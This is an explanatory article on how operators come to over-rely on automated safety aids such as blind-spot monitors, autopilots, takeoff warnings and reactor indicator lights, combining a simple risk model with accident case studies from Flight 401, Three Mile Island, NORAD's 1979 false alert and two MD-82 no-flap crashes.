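# Overreliance on automated safety aids: how operators stop checking other evidence, and the accidents that followed

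## What a safety aid changes in the work of the person using it

A safety aid is a device or program that detects, warns of, diagnoses or prevents a danger on behalf of a person who remains responsible for the outcome. A car's blind-spot monitor, for example, uses sensors to cover the area alongside the car that the mirrors miss, and warns the driver when another vehicle is there. The driver is still supposed to look over the shoulder before changing lanes. AAA's *Drivers Rely Too Heavily on New Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2018) reports a University of Iowa survey of people who had recently bought cars with such equipment. About a quarter of those using blind-spot monitors, or the similar alerts for crossing traffic behind the car, felt comfortable relying on the system alone. Nearly 80% of owners of blind-spot monitors did not know the device's limits, or wrongly believed that it could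 reliably detect bicycles, pedestrians or very fast vehicles.

The monitors also prevent crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017) announced a study by the institute's Jessica Cicchino of police-reported crashes in 26 US states from 2009 to 2015. Blind-spot detection cut lane-change and merging crashes by 14%, and those with injuries by 23%, according to The Day's *Lane departure warnings, blind spot detection have major effect on reducing crashes*. These reductions are net of any crashes caused by drivers who stopped checking over their shoulders because they had the monitor. An aid can therefore make driving safer overall even while some users stop making the check that would catch its mistakes.

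Pilots, ship's officers, air traffic controllers and doctors also work with aids. The general term for someone who uses an aid is *operator*, and *overreliance* means depending on an aid more than its reliability and the consequences of an error justify.

### The vocabulary

With any safety aid, the operator can still work out what is happening from evidence other than the aid's verdict, which is called *unaided diagnosis*. It is most useful when it draws on *independent evidence*, meaning information that would still be correct if the aid had failed. A glance over the shoulder provides independent evidence, but a second warning lamp wired to the same sensor does not, because a sensor fault would stop both lamps from lighting.

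Calling a skipped check overreliance implies that the operator should have made it. Skipping it may be sensible if the aid almost never fails and a mistake would do little harm. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call overreliance "misuse" and list failures of monitoring and biased decisions among its results. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, are wary of the word because it can suggest a cause, such as too much faith in computers, when the evidence establishes only a behaviour. A remedy aimed at the wrong cause will not work. Surveys call for similar caution. In slides for the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, the psychologist Christopher Wickens separates trust, which is an attitude, from dependence, which is a behaviour, and notes that the correlation between them is often low. The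 drivers who told the Iowa researchers that they felt comfortable without a shoulder check were therefore not necessarily the ones who stopped looking.

One form of overreliance is *automation complacency*, which means checking an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. For example, a driver may never wonder whether mud has covered the monitor's sensor. Another is *automation bias*, which means relying on an aid's output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself, as when a driver sees no warning light and concludes without looking that the lane is empty. One driver can easily do both, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation (2010)* treats them as overlapping effects in which attention plays the central part.

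Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, the operator misses a problem because the aid did not report it, such as when a driver moves into the path of a cyclist the monitor failed to detect. In a *commission error*, the operator follows the aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it, such as when a driver obeys a navigation program and turns past a no-entry sign. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the same two terms but applies "automation bias" to overreliance in general, including lax monitoring. The narrower sense is more useful for reading accident reports because it distinguishes an officer who never checked the equipment from one who checked it and ignored everything else.

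How an aid fails affects how well its user copes. An *announced failure* comes with a clear sign, such as a message that the blind-spot monitor is unavailable, while a *silent failure* comes with none. Warning devices are especially prone to silent failure, because the driver sees an unlit lamp whether the lamp is dead or the lane is empty. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues tested something close to this distinction in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They gave people a decision aid that worked correctly time after time, then either withdrew its advice or made the advice wrong. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who get no advice at least know that they must do the diagnosis themselves.

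Automation bias persists with new AI tools, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct an error when the correction took extra effort or when they held a more favourable view of AI. The size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions, so a rate measured in one job does not apply to another.

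Overreliance is easy to confuse with two other problems. The first is *mode confusion*, in which the operator misunderstands which of several modes a machine is in. A driver may believe that the cruise control is keeping its distance from the car ahead when it is only holding a set speed. This driver may be watching the road and the dashboard closely but has misunderstood what the machine will do. More checking of outside evidence might still prevent an accident, but the fault lies in how the machine displays its state or how the driver learned to use it. A related misunderstanding appeared in the AAA survey, where nearly 40% of owners either did not know the limits of their collision-warning and automatic-braking systems or confused the two, believing that a system built only to sound a warning could also brake.

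The other problem is loss of skill. An operator who has let the aid do a task for months may look at all the right evidence but no longer interpret it well. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after three months of working with it. Reminding such operators to check will not help much, because they need practice. Over a long career the two problems probably make each other worse, since operators who stop checking other evidence also stop practising how to interpret it.

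### Counting the operator and the aid as two defences

Engineers often treat the aid and the operator as two defences against the same danger, so that an accident requires both to fail. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked through this reasoning for a program that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. In the procedure that best fits the program's purpose, the doctor reads the films without the program's marks, then looks at the marks and gives full attention to every feature that either the doctor or the program has picked out. A feature escapes examination only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one is no more or less likely when the other has missed, the chance that both miss a feature is the product of their separate chances of missing it.

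Suppose an operator working without an aid misses 1 danger in 100, the base error rate for diagnosis in *SPAR-H* (a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants), and the aid misses 1 in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the operator and the aid will both miss the same danger once in 100,000 dangers.

The weak point of this calculation is the figure of 1 in 100, which is the miss rate of a person who knows they have no aid. The calculation should instead use the rate at which the operator misses dangers that the aid has already missed. That rate will be much higher for someone who has come to wait for the alarm. If reliance makes the operator miss half of what the aid misses, both fail once in 2,000 dangers, which is 50 times worse than the calculated rate but still 20 times better than having no aid.

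Suppose an operator working without the aid misses a fraction *u* of dangers. The aid misses a fraction *a*, and the operator using it misses a fraction *h* of those the aid misses. With the aid, a fraction *a* × *h* of dangers then lead to accidents, so the aid does net harm only when *a* × *h* is greater than *u*. Since *h* cannot exceed 1, an aid that misses fewer dangers than the unaided operator cannot do net harm under this rule, even if the operator stops looking altogether.

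If an aid misses 1 danger in 20 and an operator working without it misses 1 in 100, people would be safer without the aid when the operator misses more than a fifth of the dangers it misses. This break-even point is *u* divided by *a*, where *u* is the operator's miss rate without the aid and *a* is the aid's miss rate.

| Aid misses | Operator misses, once the aid has failed | Both miss | Compared with no aid (1 in 100) |
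|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 times better |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 20 times better |
| 1 in 1,000 | all | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times better |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 (independent) | 1 in 2,000 | 20 times better |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 | no change |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 40 | 2.5 times worse |

A mediocre aid with a fully alert operator gives the same protection, 1 in 2,000, as an excellent aid with an operator who catches only half of its misses. This is one reason it can make sense to install an aid that misses more than people do. As Strigini and colleagues point out, a program that is good at detecting the cancers doctors find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others. But its value depends on doctors continuing to look for the rest.

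### Where the simple rule breaks down

The rule assumes that a working aid always prevents the accident, but operators sometimes misread a correct warning or respond too late. Strigini and colleagues therefore use a fuller equation that includes these cases. If *s* is the operator's miss rate when the aid works, the total miss rate is *s* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a*, and the aid does net harm when this total exceeds *u*. The added term can make up most of the total. If operators mishandle 1 correct warning in 200, the excellent aid in the table, with its half-attentive operator, goes from 20 times better than no aid to less than twice as good.

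The user's own errors also limit how much a better machine can help. In an invented example by Strigini and colleagues, with realistic orders of magnitude, doctors miss 14% of easy cancers and 40% of difficult ones even when the program has marked them correctly. The overall miss rate is 18.9%. Cutting the program's misses on easy cases by 90% lowers the overall rate only to 18.7%, while the same improvement on the rarer difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%.

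These estimates hold the doctors' behaviour fixed, but a better aid may change it. Suppose the operator of the 1-in-1,000 aid catches half of its misses. If engineers halve those misses and the operator then stops catching any, the rate of double misses stays at 1 in 2,000. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is.

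Aids and people may also fail on the same hard cases, which raises the number of double misses even without overreliance. Suppose one danger in ten is hard to detect and all misses come from this group. The operator misses a tenth of the hard dangers and the aid misses a hundredth, so their overall miss rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, as before. Even if the two fail independently within the hard group, they both miss 1 danger in 10,000, ten times the figure given by multiplying their overall rates. The difference between the true figure and that product is the *covariance* of the two miss rates, a measure of how far they rise and fall together from case to case.

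Reliability engineers know the effect from systems with no human operator. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood) showed that such variation makes systems with backup components less reliable than they would be if the components failed independently. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) treats it as well known that one cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two software channels. Nuclear risk analysts similarly correct for dependence between one human action and the next. They choose among five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, in THERP, the method that Yang and Park set out to revise in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

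This makes overreliance harder to prove. In the example, the operator looks as hard as ever but misses a tenth of the dangers that the aid misses, ten times the usual rate. Strigini and colleagues warn of the same problem in trial data, where doctors may do much worse on the films where the program failed simply because those films are harder to read. To show that reliance is to blame, a researcher has to compare people with and without the aid on the same cases.

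### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write reports about accidents, so their files contain the cases where an aid failed and the operator did not make up for it. They seldom report on cases where a warning worked and the crew then levelled off or braked. With the figures used above, 100,000 dangers would lead to 1,000 accidents without an aid. With an aid that misses 1 danger in 1,000 and an operator who misses half of those, there would be 50. All 50 reports would accurately describe an aid that failed and a person who did not catch the failure, although the aid had prevented 950 accidents. With an aid that misses 1 in 20 and the same operator, there would be 2,500 accidents, 1,500 more than with no aid, but each report would read much like those 50.

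A single accident report can establish what the aid did, which independent evidence was available, and who looked at it. Judging whether the aid did more good than harm requires rates, which come from comparing people who have the aid with people who do not, as Cicchino did for blind-spot monitors, or from an experiment in which the researchers decide when the aid will fail.

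## The first warnings, 1972–1980: an airliner, a reactor and a missile alert

Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 with 176 people on board, crashed in the Florida Everglades shortly before midnight on 29 December 1972. Ninety-nine people died in the crash, and two survivors later died of their injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board found only one fault in the aircraft before impact, an indicator light in which both bulbs had burned out (*Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA*, 1973).

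On the approach to Miami, the green light that should have confirmed that the nose wheel was locked down did not come on. The crew broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west. The captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, and both pilots then worked on the light. The first officer pulled out the lens assembly and could not get it back in. The captain helped, and twice told the second officer to go into the equipment bay below the cockpit and look at the wheel's locking rods through an optical sight. An Eastern maintenance specialist riding in the cockpit eventually went down there too.

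The crew spent several minutes looking for independent evidence of whether the gear light was right, but nobody checked the aircraft's height, which they had left to the autopilot.

That autopilot could hold an altitude, but it also had a basic mode called control wheel steering. In this mode it held only the angle of the aircraft's nose and wings, and changed that angle whenever a pilot pressed lightly on the control wheel. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was in use, switched off altitude hold and left the autopilot in the basic mode. The autopilot's lever stayed in the engaged position. The only signs of the change were that a light on the panel above the instruments went out and "ALT" disappeared from each pilot's display.

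The flight recorder registered a slight downward jolt 288 seconds before the crash, just as the captain was telling the second officer to go below. The NTSB thought the captain might have pushed the wheel while turning to speak. The aircraft lost 100 feet, and nobody corrected the descent for about 30 seconds. At that point the first officer was also selecting a new heading, which meant using the autopilot's controls, so he had a good chance to see which functions were on.

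About 160 seconds before the crash, the engine power began to fall in steps. Investigators believed that one or both pilots reduced it deliberately because the aircraft was flying faster than they wanted, and that they looked only at the airspeed indicators. The aircraft descended because altitude hold was off. If it had been on, the autopilot would have raised the nose to keep the aircraft level.

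| Evidence of the descent | Time before the crash | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| "ALT" indications going out | About 288 seconds | Nobody mentioned it |
| Altimeters and vertical speed indicators | Throughout the descent | Nobody acted on them until the last seconds |
| Altitude chime, set off by a 250-foot deviation | 94 seconds | It sounded once, for half a second, and nobody commented |
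| Amber light meant to flash along with the chime | None | Eastern's version of the aircraft disabled it below 2,500 feet |
| Reading of 900 feet on the controller's radar display | A little over 32 seconds | The controller asked a general question that did not mention altitude |
| Radio altimeter tone | 2 seconds | Too late to help |
| View outside | Throughout the descent | The air was clear, but it was a moonless night over an unlit swamp |

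The chime sounded when the aircraft was still at about 1,750 feet, so a glance at an altimeter at any time in the next minute would probably have saved it. The controller could also have helped, because he had seen a reading of 900 feet. But his equipment sometimes displayed a wrong altitude for up to three radar sweeps, so he did not assume the reading was correct. He asked the crew, "how are things comin' along out there?" They were preoccupied with the landing gear and answered that they would like to turn round and come back in. The prompt reply persuaded him that they were in no immediate danger, and he went back to his five other flights. Seven seconds before the crash, the first officer said that they had done something to the altitude.

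The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes, and blamed their preoccupation with the gear light. It also found that the captain had not made sure one pilot was watching the aircraft's progress. The NTSB discussed overreliance in its analysis but did not include it in the statement of cause. Investigators wrote that crews relied more on automatic equipment as it became more reliable, and that supervision of the flight suffered when something more pressing came up. Pilots testified that they depended on the autopilot more than its designers had expected.

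Distraction and overreliance are hard to separate here, since the crew felt able to give the light their full attention only because they believed the autopilot was holding their height. The crew also showed some mode confusion. They did not know how light a touch would change the aircraft's attitude in control wheel steering, and they had had little chance to learn because Eastern forbade its pilots to fly in that mode.

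### Three Mile Island

Nobody on Flight 401 looked at the altimeters in time. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the operators saw many of the readings that showed what was wrong but explained them away. *The Need for Change* (1979), by the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which the mathematician John Kemeny chaired, is the fullest early account.

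In a reactor of this type, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, controls the pressure. A relief valve on top of the pressuriser opens if the pressure rises too far and lets steam out through a pipe into a drain tank. If the relief valve sticks open, operators can stop the flow by closing a second valve, the block valve.

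Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. With less heat carried away, the pressure in the reactor rose, and the relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down as designed, all within about eight seconds. A few seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, and the control system cut the electric power holding it open. But the valve stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it.

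In the control room, the indicator light for the valve went out. The plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, had added the light after the valve opened unexpectedly in March 1978, during the reactor's start-up period. Before that, the operators had no indication of the valve's position. But the light was wired to the power supply that opened the valve. It was lit when the valve had power, so a dark light meant only that the control system had signalled the valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Because the light did not measure the valve's position, it could not warn them if the valve stuck. A sensor on the valve itself would have provided independent evidence.

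Several other readings pointed to an open valve:

- The drain pipe below the valve was hot. One of the plant's procedures treated 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. The recorded temperature reached about 285°F.
- An alarm at 4:11 a.m. signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the reactor building. About four minutes later a safety disc on the drain tank burst under the pressure of the steam and water coming in.
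- Pressure in the reactor kept falling, which is what happens when a cooling system leaks.

The operators had two explanations for the hot pipe. The relief valve or one near it had been leaking slightly for some time, so they were used to temperatures close to 200°F. They also knew that the valve had just opened, and the shift supervisor, William Zewe, expected the pipe to take a while to cool. Both explanations were sensible, and together they made the best evidence of an open valve look normal. The gauges for the drain tank were on the back of the main control panels, out of sight. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the sump alarm was one of many.

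Their biggest mistake came from another instrument, which showed the water level in the pressuriser rising while the pressure fell. The level was rising because water and steam were rushing towards the open valve, while the core was running short of water. No instrument measured the water level in the core. Training had taught the operators to fear filling the pressuriser completely, because they would then lose the steam cushion that controlled the pressure. They concluded that the reactor had too much water, and within about five minutes they had cut back the emergency pumps that had started automatically to replace the lost water.

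Overreliance on the light therefore explains only part of the accident. The dark light seemed to rule out the most obvious explanation for the falling pressure, but it was the operators' training that led them to believe the system was too full and to override a safety system that was working correctly. The commission blamed their errors on poor training, confusing procedures and the failure of the industry and its regulator to act on earlier incidents. Nobody had passed on to the operators at Three Mile Island the lesson of a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977. A relief valve there had also stuck open, and the operators had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was unharmed because it was running at low power.

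At Three Mile Island the relief valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its supply, and much of the core was badly damaged. Operators closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m. Edward Frederick, an operator on duty from the start, testified that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. The decision may instead have followed a question from Leland Rogers, the reactor manufacturer's site representative, who asked during a telephone conference whether the block valve was shut. Either way, the prompt came from someone who had not spent two hours interpreting each new reading on the assumption that the relief valve was closed.

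### The false missile alert of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado saw what looked like a large Soviet missile attack on their screens. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. The warning came from test data simulating an attack, which had got into the live warning computer. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater examined the incident in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

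Military commanders responded to the warning by sending fighters into the air. Meanwhile, the duty officers checked it against the sensors that were supposed to have produced it. Satellites could detect the heat of missile launches, and radars could detect the missiles as they came nearer, but neither had picked up any sign of an attack. The officers cancelled the alert after about six minutes.

Direct access to the raw data made this possible. The fault was in the computer that combined the sensors' reports and displayed the result, so the reports themselves were still correct. An officer who could see only the display would have had nothing to compare it with. There were also two kinds of sensor, which work on different physical principles and are unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

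The officers also had enough time to check, though not much. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive, long enough for a six-minute check. One launched from a submarine near the US coast could have arrived in perhaps ten minutes.

Finally, the officers had a set procedure. A warning led to a series of telephone conferences, each bringing in more senior people, and the procedure required officers to check the warning against the sensors whether or not anyone was suspicious. They were well practiced, since they held the lowest level of conference dozens of times a year, usually about launches that proved harmless. Three Mile Island also had a written procedure, but it told operators to act on a pipe temperature that they had learned to regard as normal.

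The comparison makes NORAD's officers look somewhat better than they should, because their display reported a catastrophe, and anyone who receives such a report has strong reasons to check it before acting. On Flight 401 and at Three Mile Island, the autopilot lever and the valve light indicated that all was well, so there was no obvious moment to check them. Officers who were good at catching a false alarm might still have missed a real attack that the computer failed to display.

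Pilots often have far less time. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, describe a Texas International DC-9 that was taking off from Denver at about 150 knots when the control column began to shake, falsely warning that the wings were about to lose lift. The airspeed and nose angle were normal, and both pilots had experienced such false warnings before, but they had only a split second to decide. They braked, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. This was strictly a commission error, but it is hard to call it overreliance, because ignoring a genuine warning could have led to a much worse crash.

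### Wiener and Curry on automatic control and automatic monitoring

In their paper, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center in California questioned whether engineers could remove human error from flying by automating more of it. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have passed the point beyond which adding more would no longer make flying safer.

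Wiener and Curry pointed out that warning systems are a form of cockpit automation, because they take over the job of watching. At the time, people usually took the term to mean autopilots and other equipment that steers the aircraft. A pilot has to monitor a machine that takes over control, whereas a warning system monitors the pilot. Designers can automate either job without the other, so a pilot may fly by hand while a warning system watches for mistakes, or may watch an autopilot with no warning system. Wiener and Curry expected fatigue and a high workload where the crew did everything, and boredom, complacency and loss of competence where machines did.

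On Flight 401, the autopilot had control, the crew were supposed to monitor it, and the altitude chime was meant to alert them if they missed a deviation. Wiener and Curry describe the autopilot as having disengaged, one of several cases in which autopilots had failed so gently that nobody noticed. In an earlier case, a Pan American Boeing 707 lost 30,000 feet over the Atlantic before its crew recovered. But the NTSB concluded from the L-1011's flight recorder that its autopilot had remained engaged and had stopped holding altitude. A pilot who checked the autopilot's lever would therefore have found it in the right place, and would have needed evidence of the aircraft's actual height to discover the problem.

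One success of automatic monitoring was the ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when, for example, an aircraft is descending too fast near the ground. Congress required the system in 1974, and the NTSB had cited the crash of Flight 401 when it urged regulators to hurry. Wiener and Curry report a dramatic fall in crashes into terrain, both in the United States and worldwide. They judged the system very favourably on balance, although pilots often complained about its false alarms.

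They gave no figures, and a fall after 1974 does not show how much the device contributed. Controllers' radar computers, for instance, also gained low-altitude warnings during the 1970s. Still, crews who fly into the ground often do so because they do not know how close it is, and the device supplies that information. Wiener and Curry note that it is impossible to know how many aircraft it saved.

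A crew may also fail to act on an alarm. On one approach that Wiener and Curry describe, the ground proximity warning went off three times, and company procedures required the crew to respond. The captain continued, crossed the start of the runway 61 knots too fast and ran off the far end. The number of warnings was growing, partly because manufacturers tended to add one after each serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and alerts, and the later 747 had 455.

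### When a backup becomes the main defence

One research question in Wiener and Curry's paper was under what conditions operators rely on a warning system as the primary device rather than as a backup, and whether this is sound practice. Later accidents would raise the same question repeatedly. Suppose a pilot is meant to read the altimeter regularly, with a chime to catch any lapse. If the pilot gradually stops reading the altimeter and waits for the chime, the cockpit has one defence where its designers counted on two, but the equipment is the same and nothing looks different until the chime fails.

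They did not answer the second half of the question. Relying entirely on a chime that seldom fails is still safer than having no chime, but it gives up most of the protection of using the chime and the altimeter together. The change is also easy to miss, because while the chime keeps working, the pilot has no reason to go back to checking the altimeter and a supervisor sees no sign that anything is wrong.

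Some proposed improvements could make this worse. In 1980 the industry was moving towards "smart" warning systems that would suppress obvious false alarms and rank the rest by importance. Wiener and Curry saw the need for them, since one fault could set off many alarms. But they asked whether the logic would become too complicated for crews to check, so that they would have to rely on it. They also asked whether crews would recognise when the system had ranked the alarms wrongly.

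Wiener and Curry were also concerned about how often equipment fails. People who use very unreliable equipment expect trouble and get practice in dealing with it, and very reliable equipment seldom gives them any. They suggested that an intermediate level of reliability might be the most insidious, because the equipment seems dependable but still fails often enough to catch people unprepared.

This could happen as in the following example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose one device fails on 1 occasion in 10 and its wary operator misses 1 failure in 20, so a failure goes unnoticed on 1 occasion in 200. A better device fails on only 1 occasion in 50, but its operator has come to trust it and misses half of the failures, so a failure goes unnoticed on 1 occasion in 100, twice as often. A device that fails only once in 10,000 occasions would be far safer than either, even if its operator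 never noticed a failure.

The middle device is the most dangerous in this example because it fails a fifth as often as the first device, but its operator misses ten times the share of failures. If the operator's attention declined more slowly than the failure rate, every improvement in the device would reduce the risk. Wiener and Curry had no measurements to show which declines faster in practice, and they presented the idea only as plausible.

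Wiener and Curry had somewhat more evidence about automation's effects on pilots, though it was mostly testimony. A flight training manager wrote to them about good first officers who had spent as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these pilots moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, they showed "inactivity or complacency", and the airline doubled their training time on regular routes. Other instructors had noticed a loss of manual skill. Some pilots had apparently noticed it too, and regularly switched off the autopilot to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry knew of no accident in which investigators had named a loss of manual skill as a contributing factor.

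In their guidelines for designers, Wiener and Curry treat monitoring as work that takes time. Operators generally deal first with any new event that needs a response, as the crew of Flight 401 did with their light. Wiener and Curry therefore advised designers to keep peaks of workload low enough to leave time for monitoring, and to make automatic systems easy to understand so that users can tell when one is going wrong. They also wanted airlines to train pilots to monitor and to evaluate how well they do it. It was still unclear whether even well-trained people could watch a reliable machine attentively for long, and in 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that they could not.

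## Airliners, 1984–2013: speed control and takeoff warnings

Wiener and Curry had distinguished two jobs that automation does, control and monitoring. Airline accidents over the next three decades involved both. The autothrottle controls the engines, usually to hold a speed the pilots have chosen. The takeoff configuration warning monitors the pilots and sounds if they open the throttles for takeoff before setting the wings correctly.

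Before takeoff, an airliner's crew use a single lever to extend panels called slats from the front edge of each wing and flaps from the rear edge, so that the aircraft can leave the ground at a manageable speed. Without them, the wings may lose lift, or stall, within seconds of leaving the runway. Crews therefore use a checklist to confirm the setting, and the takeoff warning is a backup in case they forget.

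Two McDonnell Douglas MD-82 crews took off without extending the flaps or slats, 21 years apart, and the takeoff warning did not sound either time. Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed at Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The only survivor from the aircraft was a four-year-old child. Spanair Flight 5022 crashed at Madrid on 20 August 2008, killing 154 of the 172 on board. The official accounts are the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) and *Report A-032/2008*, which Spain's accident investigation commission, the CIAIAC, approved in July 2011.

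### How the crews missed the flaps

At Northwest, the first officer lowered the flaps once the aircraft had left the parking area, and did not have to tell the captain. At Detroit, the first officer had to listen to a recording of airport and weather information at that point and, because the airport had just switched runways, check whether the aircraft was light enough for a shorter one. The captain then missed a turn, and the crew needed a new route. By the time the first officer was free, the aircraft was well past the place where the flaps normally went down. The NTSB thought both pilots might then have assumed out of habit that the flaps were out, since on all other flights they were by that stage.

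The taxi checklist should have exposed the mistake, because its first item required both pilots to check the flaps and slats and confirm them aloud. The captain did not call for the checklist, and the first officer did not ask about it. Other checklists followed specific events, such as the closing of the cabin door or the start of the last engine, but the crew could read the taxi checklist at any point on the way to the runway, so no event reminded them of it.

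The Spanair crew had already set the flaps correctly once that day. They taxied out, noticed that a probe for measuring the outside air temperature was overheating, and returned to a parking stand, where mechanics disconnected its heater. The crew then prepared the aircraft again, more than an hour late. CIAIAC identified four points at which they could have got the flaps right:

- The first officer was used to moving the lever when the captain asked for flaps, and this time the captain did not ask.
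- Flaps were the ninth and last item on the checklist that followed engine start. Just before the first officer reached it, the captain interrupted with an instruction to request permission to taxi.
- The crew left out the takeoff briefing at the end of the taxi checklist, which covers the flap setting.
- As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer ran through the final checks and gave the flap angle as "eleven". That was the planned angle, but the flaps were at zero.

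CIAIAC attributed the last of these to expectation bias, the tendency to see what one is used to seeing. The captain had to look outside to line up with the runway, so could not catch the error. The first officer was also preoccupied with whether the autothrottle would work, and had mentioned it five times.

Both cockpits contained other evidence that the wings were not ready.

| Evidence | Detroit, 1987 | Madrid, 2008 |
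|---|---|---|
| Flap display and slat light | At the edge of the area pilots watch during takeoff, or outside it | First officer called out the planned angle without reading the real one |
| Green light for reserve engine thrust, which needs the slats out | Unlit, and nobody remarked on it | Very probably unlit, but the crew may not have known what that meant |
| Autothrottle | Would not engage at first, because the crew had skipped a setting on the taxi checklist | Gave no clue to the flap setting |
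| Takeoff warning | Silent | Silent |
| Stall warning after liftoff | Crew probably blamed a sudden change in the wind | First officer asked whether an engine had failed |

A crew could still recover after liftoff, but had very little time. The Detroit aircraft was flyable for about 14 seconds, and the Madrid aircraft was in the air for ten. The NTSB calculated that with only the slats extended, Flight 255 would have passed 500 feet above the light pole it struck. A Boeing 737 crew did recover in 2005, after taking off from Washington without flaps and with a takeoff warning that wasn't working. According to a pilot's report that CIAIAC cites, the first officer realised what was wrong when the control column began to shake, and lowered the flaps.

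### Why the warnings were silent

The NTSB traced the Detroit failure partly through the cockpit sound recording. When an MD-82 is about to stall, two speakers play the word "stall" slightly out of step, which produces an echo. The recording had no echo because only the first officer's speaker had worked. The captain's stall voice and the takeoff warning shared a power supply, so that supply must have been dead.

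Investigators traced the fault to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. The NTSB could not determine whether someone had pulled it to stop a nuisance alarm, an overload had tripped it, or a film on its contacts had blocked the current while it looked closed. The crew's check of the breaker panels had taken about two seconds. The manufacturer had written to airlines four times between 1981 and 1983 about unreliable breakers of this type, according to a Detroit News story summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987).

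This failure was silent. The cockpit had a light for faults in the warning unit, but it covered only the unit's internal parts and stayed dark when the unit lost outside power. The manufacturer's safety analysis had wrongly stated that the light would come on in that case. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, testified that the agency would have approved the design even with a correct analysis, because pilots had other ways to check the wings.

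At Madrid the recording did contain the echo, so CIAIAC could rule out a loss of power to the unit. It instead suspected a relay called R2-5, which switches several systems between their ground and air settings. When the aircraft takes off, the relay turns off the takeoff warning and allows the temperature probe's heater to come on. If the relay sticks in the air position, the probe heats up on the ground and the takeoff warning doesn't work.

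Investigators disconnected the relay on a similar aircraft and advanced the throttles with the flaps wrongly set. The warning did not sound, and the only unusual reading was a high probe temperature. If the relay had failed in this way at Madrid, the crew and mechanics spent half an hour on the only visible sign that the warning was not working, then removed that sign by cutting power to the heater. CIAIAC thought they could hardly have connected the heating with the warning. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, had received 103 reports of improper probe heating, and airlines had most often fixed it by replacing this relay. But the maintenance manual had no section on finding out why a probe was heating on the ground. Three examinations of the relay from the wreckage did not prove that it had failed in this way.

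### What changed after 1987

Two weeks after the Detroit crash, McDonnell Douglas advised airlines to test the takeoff warning before every flight. Northwest crews had been testing it mainly when they took over an aircraft. Frequent testing matters a great deal for a device that can fail without the crew noticing. Suppose a warning fails during 1 flight in 10,000 and an aircraft makes five flights a day. If the crew test the warning only before the first flight, it will not work on about 2 takeoffs in 10,000. Testing before every flight would miss only failures between the test and the takeoff.

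CIAIAC found that some European operators had not adopted the change, although the NTSB had written that all operators of the type had. The Scandinavian airline SAS, which owned Spanair and had supplied its MD-82 checklists, received the message but did not include the test. Spanair's crews tested the takeoff warning only before the first flight of the day, and on the day of the accident the aircraft had already flown from Barcelona. A test before the second departure might have revealed the fault, and probably would have if the relay had caused it.

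The design of the warning also stayed much the same. The NTSB asked the FAA to require that the fault light come on when the unit lost power, and to write guidelines for such warnings. In 1993 the FAA published design criteria that treated the loss of a takeoff warning as a serious hazard, but regulators did not apply them to older models. The MD-82's warning remained classed as "non-essential", so it did not need a backup or an indication of failure. Yet the rules forbade airlines to send the aircraft out with the warning out of order. CIAIAC called this inconsistent, because a crew could break the rule with no way of knowing it.

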